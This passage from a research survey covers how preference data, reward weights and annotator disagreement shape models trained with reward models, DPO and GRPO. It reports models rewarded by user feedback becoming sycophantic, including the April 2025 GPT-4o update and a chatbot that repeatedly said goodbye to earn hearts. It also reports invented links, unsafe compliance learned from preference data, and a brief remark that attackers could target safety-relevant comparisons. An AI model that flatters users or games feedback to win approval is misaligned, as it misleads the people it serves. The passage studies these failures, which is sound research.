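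A figure of 71% still means many false alarms when biased labels are rare. If the scores of both groups were roughly normal with equal spread, only about one in seven of the comparisons in the top 5% by score would have a deliberately flipped label. Results were more encouraging on unaltered data, where human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 comparisons with the highest length-bias scores to be mislabelled, against 13 of 100 chosen at random.

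The validation set largely determines what the method can find. Fifty trusted comparisons were enough, but when they came from a different dataset, the figure for length bias fell from 80% to 62%. The researchers also flipped the labels with the most harmful scores and retrained, which improved accuracy on the validation sets. They had used the same sets to choose the labels, so this is little evidence that the reward model improved elsewhere.

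Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, used influence scores to choose which comparisons to remove. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. To avoid computing the inverse of the Hessian $H$, they used the conjugate-gradient method, which solves $Hx = \nabla L_{\text{val}}$ step by step without writing out the matrix. After they dropped the 10% of comparisons scored as most harmful, accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

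Removing the most helpful comparisons had a much larger effect. Dropping the top 30% reduced accuracy to about 56%. Choosing them with a cruder ranking, which ignores curvature and compares only the gradients' directions, reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance. This experiment is closer to a worst-case test of preference training than the leaderboard results are, because it involved retraining a reward model, but the effect took removing nearly a third of a small dataset.

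### Choosing pairs for DPO

For DPO, let $h$ again be the margin of a pair, and let $g$ be the gradient of $\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi(y_r \mid x)$. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, replace $H$ with the identity matrix, which gives a training pair $d$ the score

$$\beta^2\,\big(1-\sigma(h_d)\big)\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(1-\sigma(h_i)\big)\,g_i\right)^{\!\top} g_d$$

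where the sum runs over $m$ validation pairs. They reverse the sign, so high scores now indicate helpful pairs. A pair scores highly if the policy has not yet learned it and if learning it would move the parameters in the direction that the validation pairs also favour.

Pairs with middling scores were better training data than pairs with the highest scores. The researchers divided 5,000 pairs into three equal groups by score and continued DPO on each group separately, using two models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Only the middle group steadily lowered the loss on 300 test pairs. With the highest group, the loss fell and then rose, because training widened the margins of a few pairs while shrinking those of many others. The lowest group made the models worse on the test pairs.

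Zhang and colleagues conclude that the validation set imperfectly represents what people want, so training on pairs that match it too closely causes overfitting. Another possible reason is that the scores are derivatives, which predict the effect of one small step, but the models took many steps on a third of the data.

Even without the curvature matrix, scoring 5,000 pairs for a 1-billion-parameter model took ten hours, so the researchers devised a substitute that takes five minutes. It combines the policy's current margin with the difference in loss between the policy and a copy trained on the validation set, and keeps pairs in the middle range of both. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on all the data gave a win rate of 77.6% over the same model before DPO. The win rate was 84.0% with the selected 64% of pairs, 74.8% with a random 64%, and 64.3% with only the discarded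 pairs.

The selected pairs differed between models, but overlapped more within a model family than across families. A list of influential comparisons therefore has to be recomputed when the base model changes.

### How well the estimates match retraining

The usual test of influence scores is the linear datamodelling score, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes. Researchers retrain a model on each of many random subsets of the training data, and predict each model's output by adding up the influence scores in its subset. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the models' actual outputs. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applies this test to GPT-2 with 100 subsets, each containing half the training text.

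Using subsets also helps distinguish the effect of the data from variation between runs. *RL-IF* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in simulated walking robots, reports that removing one training record usually changes the final policy by a negligible amount, while retraining runs vary substantially. The study therefore removes 4,096 records at a time.

A high score on this test does not show that the predicted changes are the right size, because a rank correlation can be perfect even when every prediction is ten times too large. Accuracy on random subsets also does not guarantee accuracy on the subset with the most extreme scores, which will tend to include comparisons whose influence the method has overestimated. Min and colleagues did not compare their estimates with exact values, a check they consider infeasible for large language models. They relied instead on the success of their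 applications.

The prediction also has to match the planned change. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) stresses that even exact influence rankings can disagree if they measure different effects, such as the effect after full retraining and the effect after a brief update. Removing a comparison also differs from flipping its label. With a 90 to 10 split, flipping a dissenting label moves the gap about as far as flipping a majority one, but removing a dissenting comparison has a very different effect from removing a majority one.

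A developer who plans to drop 2,000 comparisons from one supplier can add up those comparisons' influence scores to predict whether validation loss will rise or fall. Current evidence suggests that this sum is a reasonable guide to which plans to test first, but a poor substitute for retraining.

### Features shared by many comparisons

Influence scores can show that a comparison matters without showing what the model learns from it. Some researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders to look for features that many comparisons share. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as refusals or bold text.

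*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used this method on reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 safety comparisons. The researchers identified 32 safety-related features and ranked the comparisons by how strongly these features distinguished the chosen response from the rejected one. Flipping the labels on the top 0.5% lowered the smaller model's safety score from 92 to 83 and left its score on ordinary chat unchanged. Flipping 0.5% at random resulted in a safety score of 93.

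They also removed the 2% to 10% of comparisons that seemed to contribute least to safety, and the smaller model's safety score rose by 1 to 2 points. Safety scores varied so widely between random seeds in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments that the seed could explain a gain of this size. It is a less likely explanation for the 9-point loss. Shi and colleagues measured only reward models, so the effect on a policy remains unknown. Attackers have an obvious interest in ranking comparisons by their contribution to safety.

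In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) inspect a whole preference dataset before training begins. They group related features, then measure how much more active each group is in chosen responses than in rejected ones. To find preferences that hold only in some contexts, they also sort the comparisons by topic and subtract the difference found in the rest of the dataset from each topic's difference. Without this step, a feature might look important only because chosen responses tend to be longer.

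Researchers tested the predictions on Dolci, an open preference dataset, by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and comparing its answers before and after. Across feature groups, the dataset-wide predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the answers changed, while predictions for particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%. Many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, so the training signal for them was weak.

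The inspection also revealed comparisons in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request. As these comparisons suggested, four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters complied with more harmful requests after DPO on Dolci than before. Other comparisons favoured responses that agreed with users' speculative physics or added links to answers on sensitive topics. Both behaviours became more common after training, and nearly all the links were invented.

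These tests compare a model before and after training on the full dataset, so they show which way the data push the model but not what would happen if a developer removed some of the data. When Bhalla and colleagues filtered out comparisons that encouraged questionable fan fiction, DPO still made such stories somewhat more common. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the data from the earlier supervised training stage, and suspect that related comparisons in the preference data amplified what the model had already learned. Targeting one formatting habit, such as bold text, also reduced others, such as emoji and tables, because these habits often occur together.

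## Changing the mixture of preferences

Developers reweight whole kinds of preference data more often than they reweight individual comparisons. This changes the mixture proportion, the share of the training data that expresses one of two competing preferences. If half the comparisons favour bluntness and half favour flattery, giving the blunt ones a case weight of 1.1 raises their share to 52.4%, and a weight of 1.5 raises it to 60%.

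### Survey answers in eleven proportions

The most systematic measurements of this kind are in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026). The researchers took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and kept those on which two groups' most common answers differed. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They set half the questions aside and rewrote each of the others in 25 ways to make the training data. For the party comparison, this gave 2,500 examples from 100 questions.

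Every mixture used the same training questions, but the share of examples that gave the first group's answer varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. For DPO, each pair contained both groups' answers, and the mixture proportion set how often the first group's answer was preferred. For GRPO, it set how often the reward favoured that answer.

Three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) went through five training sequences. Each sequence began with supervised training on example answers. One stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. All stages before the last used an even mixture.

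The agreement score is the share of the model's answers that match the first group's majority answer, out of those that match either group's. Amplification is how much further this score is from 50% than the mixture proportion is. If 60% of the examples are Democratic and the agreement score is 75%, amplification is 15 points. Averaged over the eight uneven mixtures between 10% and 90%, amplification can be at most 25 points, and it would be −25 for a model whose score stayed at 50% whatever the data. The table averages the published figures over the three models and three group comparisons.

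| Training sequence | Amplification, questions in the training data | Amplification, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| Supervised, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| Supervised, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| Supervised, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| Supervised, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

The models exaggerated the imbalance in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, group comparison and training sequence on questions that the training data covered, but in only two on other questions. On those other questions, the agreement score still changed with the mixture, but mainly between proportions of 0.3 and 0.7, and then levelled off. The response was weakest for education, where average amplification was about −15 points, compared with −3 for party and −5 for religion.

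Training sequences ending in GRPO amplified least. The researchers suggest that GRPO receives little signal once most of a model's sampled answers agree, and that an earlier DPO stage makes such agreement more common. Low amplification may therefore mean that the model responded weakly to the last batch of data, rather than that it followed the data faithfully.

### The slope near an even split

For Llama on the party questions, the study gives enough agreement scores to calculate how steeply behaviour responds around an even mixture.

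| Training sequence | 40% Democratic | 50% | 60% | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 26% | 51% | 72% | 2.3 |
| Supervised, DPO | 24% | 53% | 75% | 2.6 |
| Supervised, GRPO | 24% | 47% | 70% | 2.3 |
| Supervised, GRPO, DPO | 25% | not given | 77% | 2.6 |

At a slope of 2.3 to 2.6, changing the answers in 25 of the 2,500 examples (1%) would shift the agreement score by two to three points. When GRPO followed DPO, the score rose from 22% at a proportion of 0.3 to 74% at 0.8, a slope of about 1.0.

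The researchers repeated the party experiments with three seeds. For Llama, the agreement score typically had a standard deviation of 2 to 6 points, so the slopes in the table have standard errors of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. All four slopes are clearly above 1, but the differences between them could be due to chance.

A simple calculation shows how such slopes could arise. If 60% of the rewritten questions, chosen at random, had Democratic answers, those answers would be the majority among the 25 versions of about 85% of the original questions. A model that followed the majority on each question would then have an agreement score of about 85%. The real models responded a little less steeply.

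### What the models learned

The agreement score counts only the model's most probable answer, so it can exaggerate the model's preference for one side. A model that gave the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question would reproduce the mixture perfectly but have an agreement score of 100%.

To check for this, the researchers compared the models' full answer distributions with those of the two groups. Amplification was smaller by this measure, especially after supervised training alone, but still positive. The check is inconclusive because the groups' distributions are often very similar. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose the first of two options. A model that gives that option a probability of 60% is beyond both groups on the Democratic side, so it again gets the highest possible score.

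The models' confidence is better evidence. On a scale where 0 means that all options are equally likely and 1 means certainty, average confidence at an even mixture was below 0.25 after supervised training alone, about 0.7 after DPO, and over 0.9 when GRPO followed DPO. Supervised models may therefore have roughly reproduced the mixture in their probabilities, whereas models trained with DPO tended to strongly favour one answer. A possible reason is that, under the formula for the optimal policy, a chance split of 14 to 11 among the versions of one question turns even odds into odds of 11 to 1 at the penalty strength used here (β = 0.1).

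Training the models to write out their reasoning before answering reduced amplification. In this separate set of runs, their agreement scores roughly matched the mixture proportion. On questions outside the training data, the models again responded less than proportionally.

The models may have learned to favour certain option numbers as well as certain opinions. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, changing the mixture usually moved the agreement score in the opposite direction from before. This makes the results for questions outside the training data harder to interpret, since a tendency to choose high or low numbers could carry over to new questions. Ordinary instruction-tuned models were also sensitive to the order of the options.

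Mixing in 12,500 unrelated exam questions, five times the number of opinion examples, did little to weaken the amplification after supervised training. The balance among the examples about a topic seems to matter more than their share of the whole dataset.

### Reversing a learned preference

A developer who discovers an unwanted preference might continue training on balanced data, but whether this works depends on the method. The researchers gave Llama supervised training on each of the eleven party mixtures, which produced starting agreement scores from 0 to 99%. They then tried to bring each model back to 50%.

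A second round of supervised training always succeeded when the final mixture was between 40 and 60% Democratic. With DPO, a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started. A model trained only on Republican answers still sided with Republicans after DPO on 60% Democratic data. It became roughly neutral at 70% and sided with Democrats at 80%.

Under the DPO objective, if the labels are evenly split, the best fit leaves the relative probabilities of the two answers unchanged, so the policy stays at its reference model, which here has the unwanted preference. Supervised training, by contrast, trains the model to reproduce the new data whatever its starting point.

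GRPO could not move the Republican model to neutral even when it rewarded only Democratic answers. This is likely because the model almost never sampled one, so all its responses received the same reward and gave no training signal. Sequences with both DPO and GRPO were also hard to reverse. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models did not reach 50% at any final mixture.

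Two models with the same agreement score can also differ in how easily later training changes them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models on 40 examples that gave the opposing party's answers to questions outside the test. Some of these models had been through three earlier stages and ended up Democratic. The fine-tuning reversed 28% of their Democratic answers if the first stage had also made the model Democratic, but 83% if it had made the model Republican.

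Preferences can pass to another model through unrelated data. Llama "teacher" models with opposite leanings answered 5,000 questions about common sense, general knowledge or arithmetic, and smaller "student" models then trained on those answers. The opposing teachers differed by 63 points in average agreement score on the questions from their own training data. Their students differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model, always in the teachers' direction. These gaps are small compared with the variation between seeds, but each is an average over many pairs of students. The transfer also occurred with arithmetic answers written as free text, so option numbers cannot be the only route.

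### Changing the weights of several rewards

Many developers train a policy on several rewards, such as helpfulness, safety and user satisfaction. They can change the balance by reweighting these rewards, without changing any preference comparisons. The covariance formula for an ideally trained policy implies that giving more weight to user satisfaction makes flattery more common if flattering answers tend to satisfy users more than other answers do.

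Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested such a change in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using the company's public chatbot, Meta AI, whose users can mark a response with a heart. They trained a reward model to predict these "Love" reactions and used it to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety with weights fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. They then compared three versions of the model, each on at least a million prompts from real users.

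| Weight on Love reward | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The farewells arose because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on the Love reward also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

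The three measures responded differently. Love reactions rose roughly in proportion to the weight, but only from 0.10% of responses to 0.13% at the highest weight. Most of the increase in farewells came with the first 0.1 of weight. Han and colleagues trained one model per weight, so variation between training runs could account for some of the differences.

A large change in weight may also barely affect behaviour. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with one reward for correct mathematics and another for answers under 4,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). These rewards came from automatic checks, not preference data. With GRPO, reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a difficult competition by less than half a percentage point. The share rose clearly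 only when the weight was reduced to 0.25.

The GRPO formula gives one possible reason. If all the sampled answers to a problem are wrong, their combined rewards differ only because the answers differ in length. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the weight on the length reward, so a weight of 0.25 produces the same update as a weight of 1. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers' own method, which normalises each reward before weighting it, gave similar results. They attribute the result to difficulty instead, as writing short answers is the easier task and the model learns it quickly, almost regardless of its weight.

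The effects of the weights became more predictable when Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers. Lowering that reward's weight then steadily increased the share of overlong answers. The new rule had a larger effect than most of the changes in weight. With GRPO, it raised the share of overlong answers from 2% to 29%.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) varied the grading instructions given to a single language-model judge, whose scores they used to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. For each of 20 values, such as empathy, one set of instructions emphasised the value and another emphasised its opposite. The researchers then measured how often the trained models agreed with users' claims that needed correction or qualification.

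After 1,000 training steps, emphasising a value led to more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it for all 20 values, with averages of 39.9% and 36.9%. The average gap was still growing, having risen from 0.3 points after ten steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3 after 1,000. The largest gap, 6 points, was for supportiveness, where the instructions rewarded responses that "validate their views". The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they chose 20 values at random, emphasising a value led to more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it in some cases and less in others.

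The effect of a weight can be hard to predict. In a smaller experiment, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) tried several weightings of three reward terms on a 3-billion-parameter model. Giving all the weight to a term that did not depend on the model's answer reduced sycophancy almost as much as the full reward did. The theory behind the method does not explain this result, which could be noise because each weighting was run only once.

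### The GPT-4o update

In the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, a change similar to the one Han and colleagues tested. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

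Other evidence makes it plausible that user feedback pushed the model towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined votes from Chatbot Arena and found that users preferred the more agreeable response in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%. In the rest, both responses were equally agreeable. When the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap widened from 9 to 23 points. For such claims in another dataset, paid annotators in five countries preferred the less agreeable response by 2 points. A preference for agreement in one source of feedback may therefore be absent from another, so the weight given to each source matters.

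The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how such changes could still combine to cause sycophancy. Suppose the main reward is 0.30 higher for an honest answer than for a flattering one, and three changes each reduce that lead by 0.12. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β = 0.1, an ideally trained policy gives the honest answer 95% of the time before the changes, 86% after one, 65% after two and 35% after three. A test of any single change would have found only the fairly small drop from 95% to 86%.

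OpenAI's trial with a small group of users was poorly suited to catching the problem. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, and the new reward had trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users in the trial liked it.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process, but standard tests can miss what models learn from feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), training models on user feedback barely changed their scores on two common sycophancy datasets.

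OpenAI did not publish the weight of the new reward or a measurement of how much sycophancy increased, so readers cannot calculate a sensitivity from this case.

### Creature metaphors

A later OpenAI case involved a reward meant only for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the model was instructed to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the reward also favoured metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses, and the next few models used it even more.

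The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it. The company also compared answers to the same training tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, even though the reward applied only with it. This can happen because a model uses the same parameters for all prompts.

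Reusing the model's own writing probably made this worse. Some responses with creature metaphors ended up in the supervised training data, so later models could learn the habit directly. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5's training had already begun. The personality was never available in GPT-5.5, but the model still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

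The 2.5% figure is the Nerdy personality's share of responses to users, not of the training data, so it does not show that 2.5% of the data changed the whole model. OpenAI did not publish the training share or the weight of the reward. Its evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy training is fairly strong, since it tracked mentions in both settings and found the reward that favoured them, but it did not report retraining a model without that reward.

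The GPT-4o and goblin cases are also known because their results were so noticeable. They show that a change in rewards can have unexpected effects across a deployed model, but not how often this happens, because companies have little reason to write about changes that had no visible effect.

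## Annotators who disagree, and what happens when they are exchanged

Careful annotators often disagree about which response is better, so exchanging one annotator for another can change the preference data even when neither makes a mistake. The effect of the exchange depends on why they disagree.

### How often annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual annotators' labels in two datasets. MultiPref, which is public, has about 10,000 preference pairs, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. Annotators were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some annotators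 strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

Raw agreement rates are hard to compare because annotators sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if annotators assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they do now. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two annotators each call 95% of responses safe, they will agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar case. Three language models graded the same answers and often agreed on one category, but kappa was low because the labels were so unbalanced.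 Across categories, kappa averaged 0.118, far below the usual threshold of 0.60 for strong agreement.

Using a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, Zhang and colleagues report agreement of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Both values are above chance but well below the threshold.

Both crowdworkers and experts labelled every pair in MultiPref, so we can calculate how the labels would change if one group replaced the other. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, so an "expert verdict" often depends on the rule for breaking ties. To avoid relying on such a rule, the paper examined the 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%, or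 about 2.5% of all pairs in the dataset. Under one tie-breaking rule, reversals rose to 29.8% of all pairs, so the choice of rule can matter much more than the clear conflicts between groups.

Most of these differences cancelled out when averaged. Six language models ranked in the same order under the experts' labels as under the crowdworkers', although their win rates typically moved by about two percentage points. Jha estimates that a similar exchange would change the order of a ten-model ranking 86% of the time, because the models' win rates would be closer together. He did not train a reward model on either set of labels. A reward model also averages over similar comparisons, so random reversals would partly cancel out there too, but consistent differences on a particular topic would not.

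### Mistakes, tastes and missing preferences

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the divided pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. Length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the cases from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators chose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Ambiguous requests contributed in about a fifth of cases, and formatting in 20% of those from MultiPref and 32% of those from HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or considered minor, contributed in 14% and 24% respectively. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

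Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether many labels express a preference at all. They draw on sixty years of survey research to distinguish four cases. An annotator may have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. An annotator may construct a preference on the spot, based on whatever seems most important. The label may come from a measurement failure, such as a misread task. Or it may express a genuine preference, which should stay much the same when someone asks again or rewords the question.

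Researchers searched two datasets for cases in which one person had rated very similar material more than once, to find unstable answers. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of such pairs. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful prompts are, the figure was 36%. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

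The researchers classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical material in PRISM. They attributed 57% to non-attitudes and 32% to preferences constructed on the spot. These percentages apply only to ratings that changed by at least 15 points, not to all labels. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgement of whether the content gave someone a reason to have a preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that unstable answers in PluriHarms would not average out like random errors, because the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half. Part of this difference could arise because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, though removing the same number at random would also change some verdicts.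 The researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

Other researchers consider disagreement worth preserving. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish errors, such as clicking the wrong button, from variation that reflects genuine ambiguity or different values. They argue that developers should preserve such variation as an end in itself (the "Selbstzweck" of the title), even when doing so doesn't make a model more accurate. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence, which one can date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A dataset that allows only one preferred answer would discard a defensible one.

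To see how common this is, Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts on locally contested subjects. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. But participants accepted 65% of responses overall, and accepting responses at random at that rate would give the same result on about 80% of prompts. Choosing a single winner therefore discards many acceptable responses, but the 79% figure isn't evidence that participants judged them from distinct cultural perspectives. Their written reasons are better evidence of that.

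The two positions are compatible, because some annotators may have stable values that differ while others have no settled view. A developer should keep a minority's labels if they express lasting values, but should ask a better question or discard the labels if the same people would answer differently when asked again. Reading the responses, as Zhang and colleagues did, shows what people might reasonably disagree about, but developers can only learn whether those preferences are stable by asking the same people again. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used datasets rarely contain these repeated judgements.

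The distinction also determines how much the labels can change when annotators are exchanged. Suppose ten annotators each label ten comparisons, and 60% of choices in the whole population favour blunt feedback over flattery. If everyone has a 60% chance of choosing bluntness each time, the share of labels favouring bluntness varies between groups of ten annotators with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, and only about 2% of groups would produce a majority for flattery. If instead 60% of people always choose bluntness and 40% always choose flattery, the standard deviation is 15.5 points and 17% of groups would produce a majority for flattery. In the second case, the developer needs more annotators, because more labels from the same ten people wouldn't make the result more representative.

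### What a single reward does with disagreement

A standard reward model gives each response one score, so training must somehow combine the preferences of everyone who supplied labels. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out the rule by which it does this. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the annotation instructions. For example, a well-known dataset combines comparisons based on helpfulness with comparisons based on harmlessness, and the input to a reward model trained on both doesn't indicate which is which.

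They proved that, in the presence of hidden context, a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses and $p(a,b)$ is the overall share of choices that favour $a$ over $b$, so the Borda count is a response's average win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score, and a penalty on large scores.

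Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, which is financial aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly benefits the majority and greatly harms the students who need the money.

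A numerical version of this example shows how the mix of annotators matters. Suppose there are three possible responses, one about the Pell Grant, one about application essays and one about interviews. High-income annotators rank essays first, interviews second and the grant last. Low-income annotators rank the grant first, essays second and interviews last. The table gives each response's average win rate against the other two.

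| Low-income annotators | Pell Grant | Essays | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 90% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| 70% | 70% | 65% | 15% |

When 60% of annotators have low incomes, most annotators prefer the Pell Grant response to each alternative, yet the essay response gets the highest score because it wins every comparison with the interview response. The Pell Grant response scores highest only when more than two-thirds of annotators have low incomes. Without the interview response, that threshold would be half.

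Replacing ten annotators in a hundred can therefore have a large effect. When 60% of annotators have low incomes, the fitted Bradley–Terry score is 0.31 higher for essays than for the grant. When 70% do, it is 0.16 higher for the grant. If the reference model is equally likely to discuss either and the penalty strength is β = 0.1, an ideally trained policy would discuss the grant in about 5% of its answers at 60% and 83% at 70%.

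The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. A student who cannot afford college without the grant has the same influence on a comparison as one who finds the information slightly boring. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to numerical ratings would instead recover each response's average value, but only if different people's ratings are comparable.

Annotators may also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the low-income annotators in the 60% case ranked essays last instead of second, the average win rate for essays would fall from 70% to 40%, and the Pell Grant response would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues use established results on voting to show that such incentives arise generally when a reward model combines different people's preferences.

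### Models trained on different groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how exchanging annotators affects trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person rated five responses on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 responses were all to prompts related to gender, and came from a model without safety filtering so that participants would see some offensive answers.

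Ratings differed only moderately between groups. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants.

The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They converted the ratings into preference pairs, with the higher-rated response preferred, and used DPO on seven base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini rated the toxicity of the trained models' answers between 0 and 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent.

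Averaged over the seven base models, training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035 (p = 0.002). Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049 (p = 0.010), and using White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046 (p = 0.001). These differences are about 3.5% to 5% of the scale.

Several technical choices had larger effects. The table compares their effects on toxicity with the effect of the raters' gender.

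| Comparison | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 |
| Five-point or binary ratings | 0.044 |
| All ratings or a majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO, trained on both toxicity and emotional awareness | 0.139 |
| All ratings or only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

In each row, the first option produced the less toxic models. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but the datasets also differed in size. Each response had 3.1 raters on average, so keeping all ratings gave about three times as many labels as a majority vote. Requiring unanimity left only about 15% of the responses, which probably explains most of that method's poor result. The binary version also left out neutral ratings.

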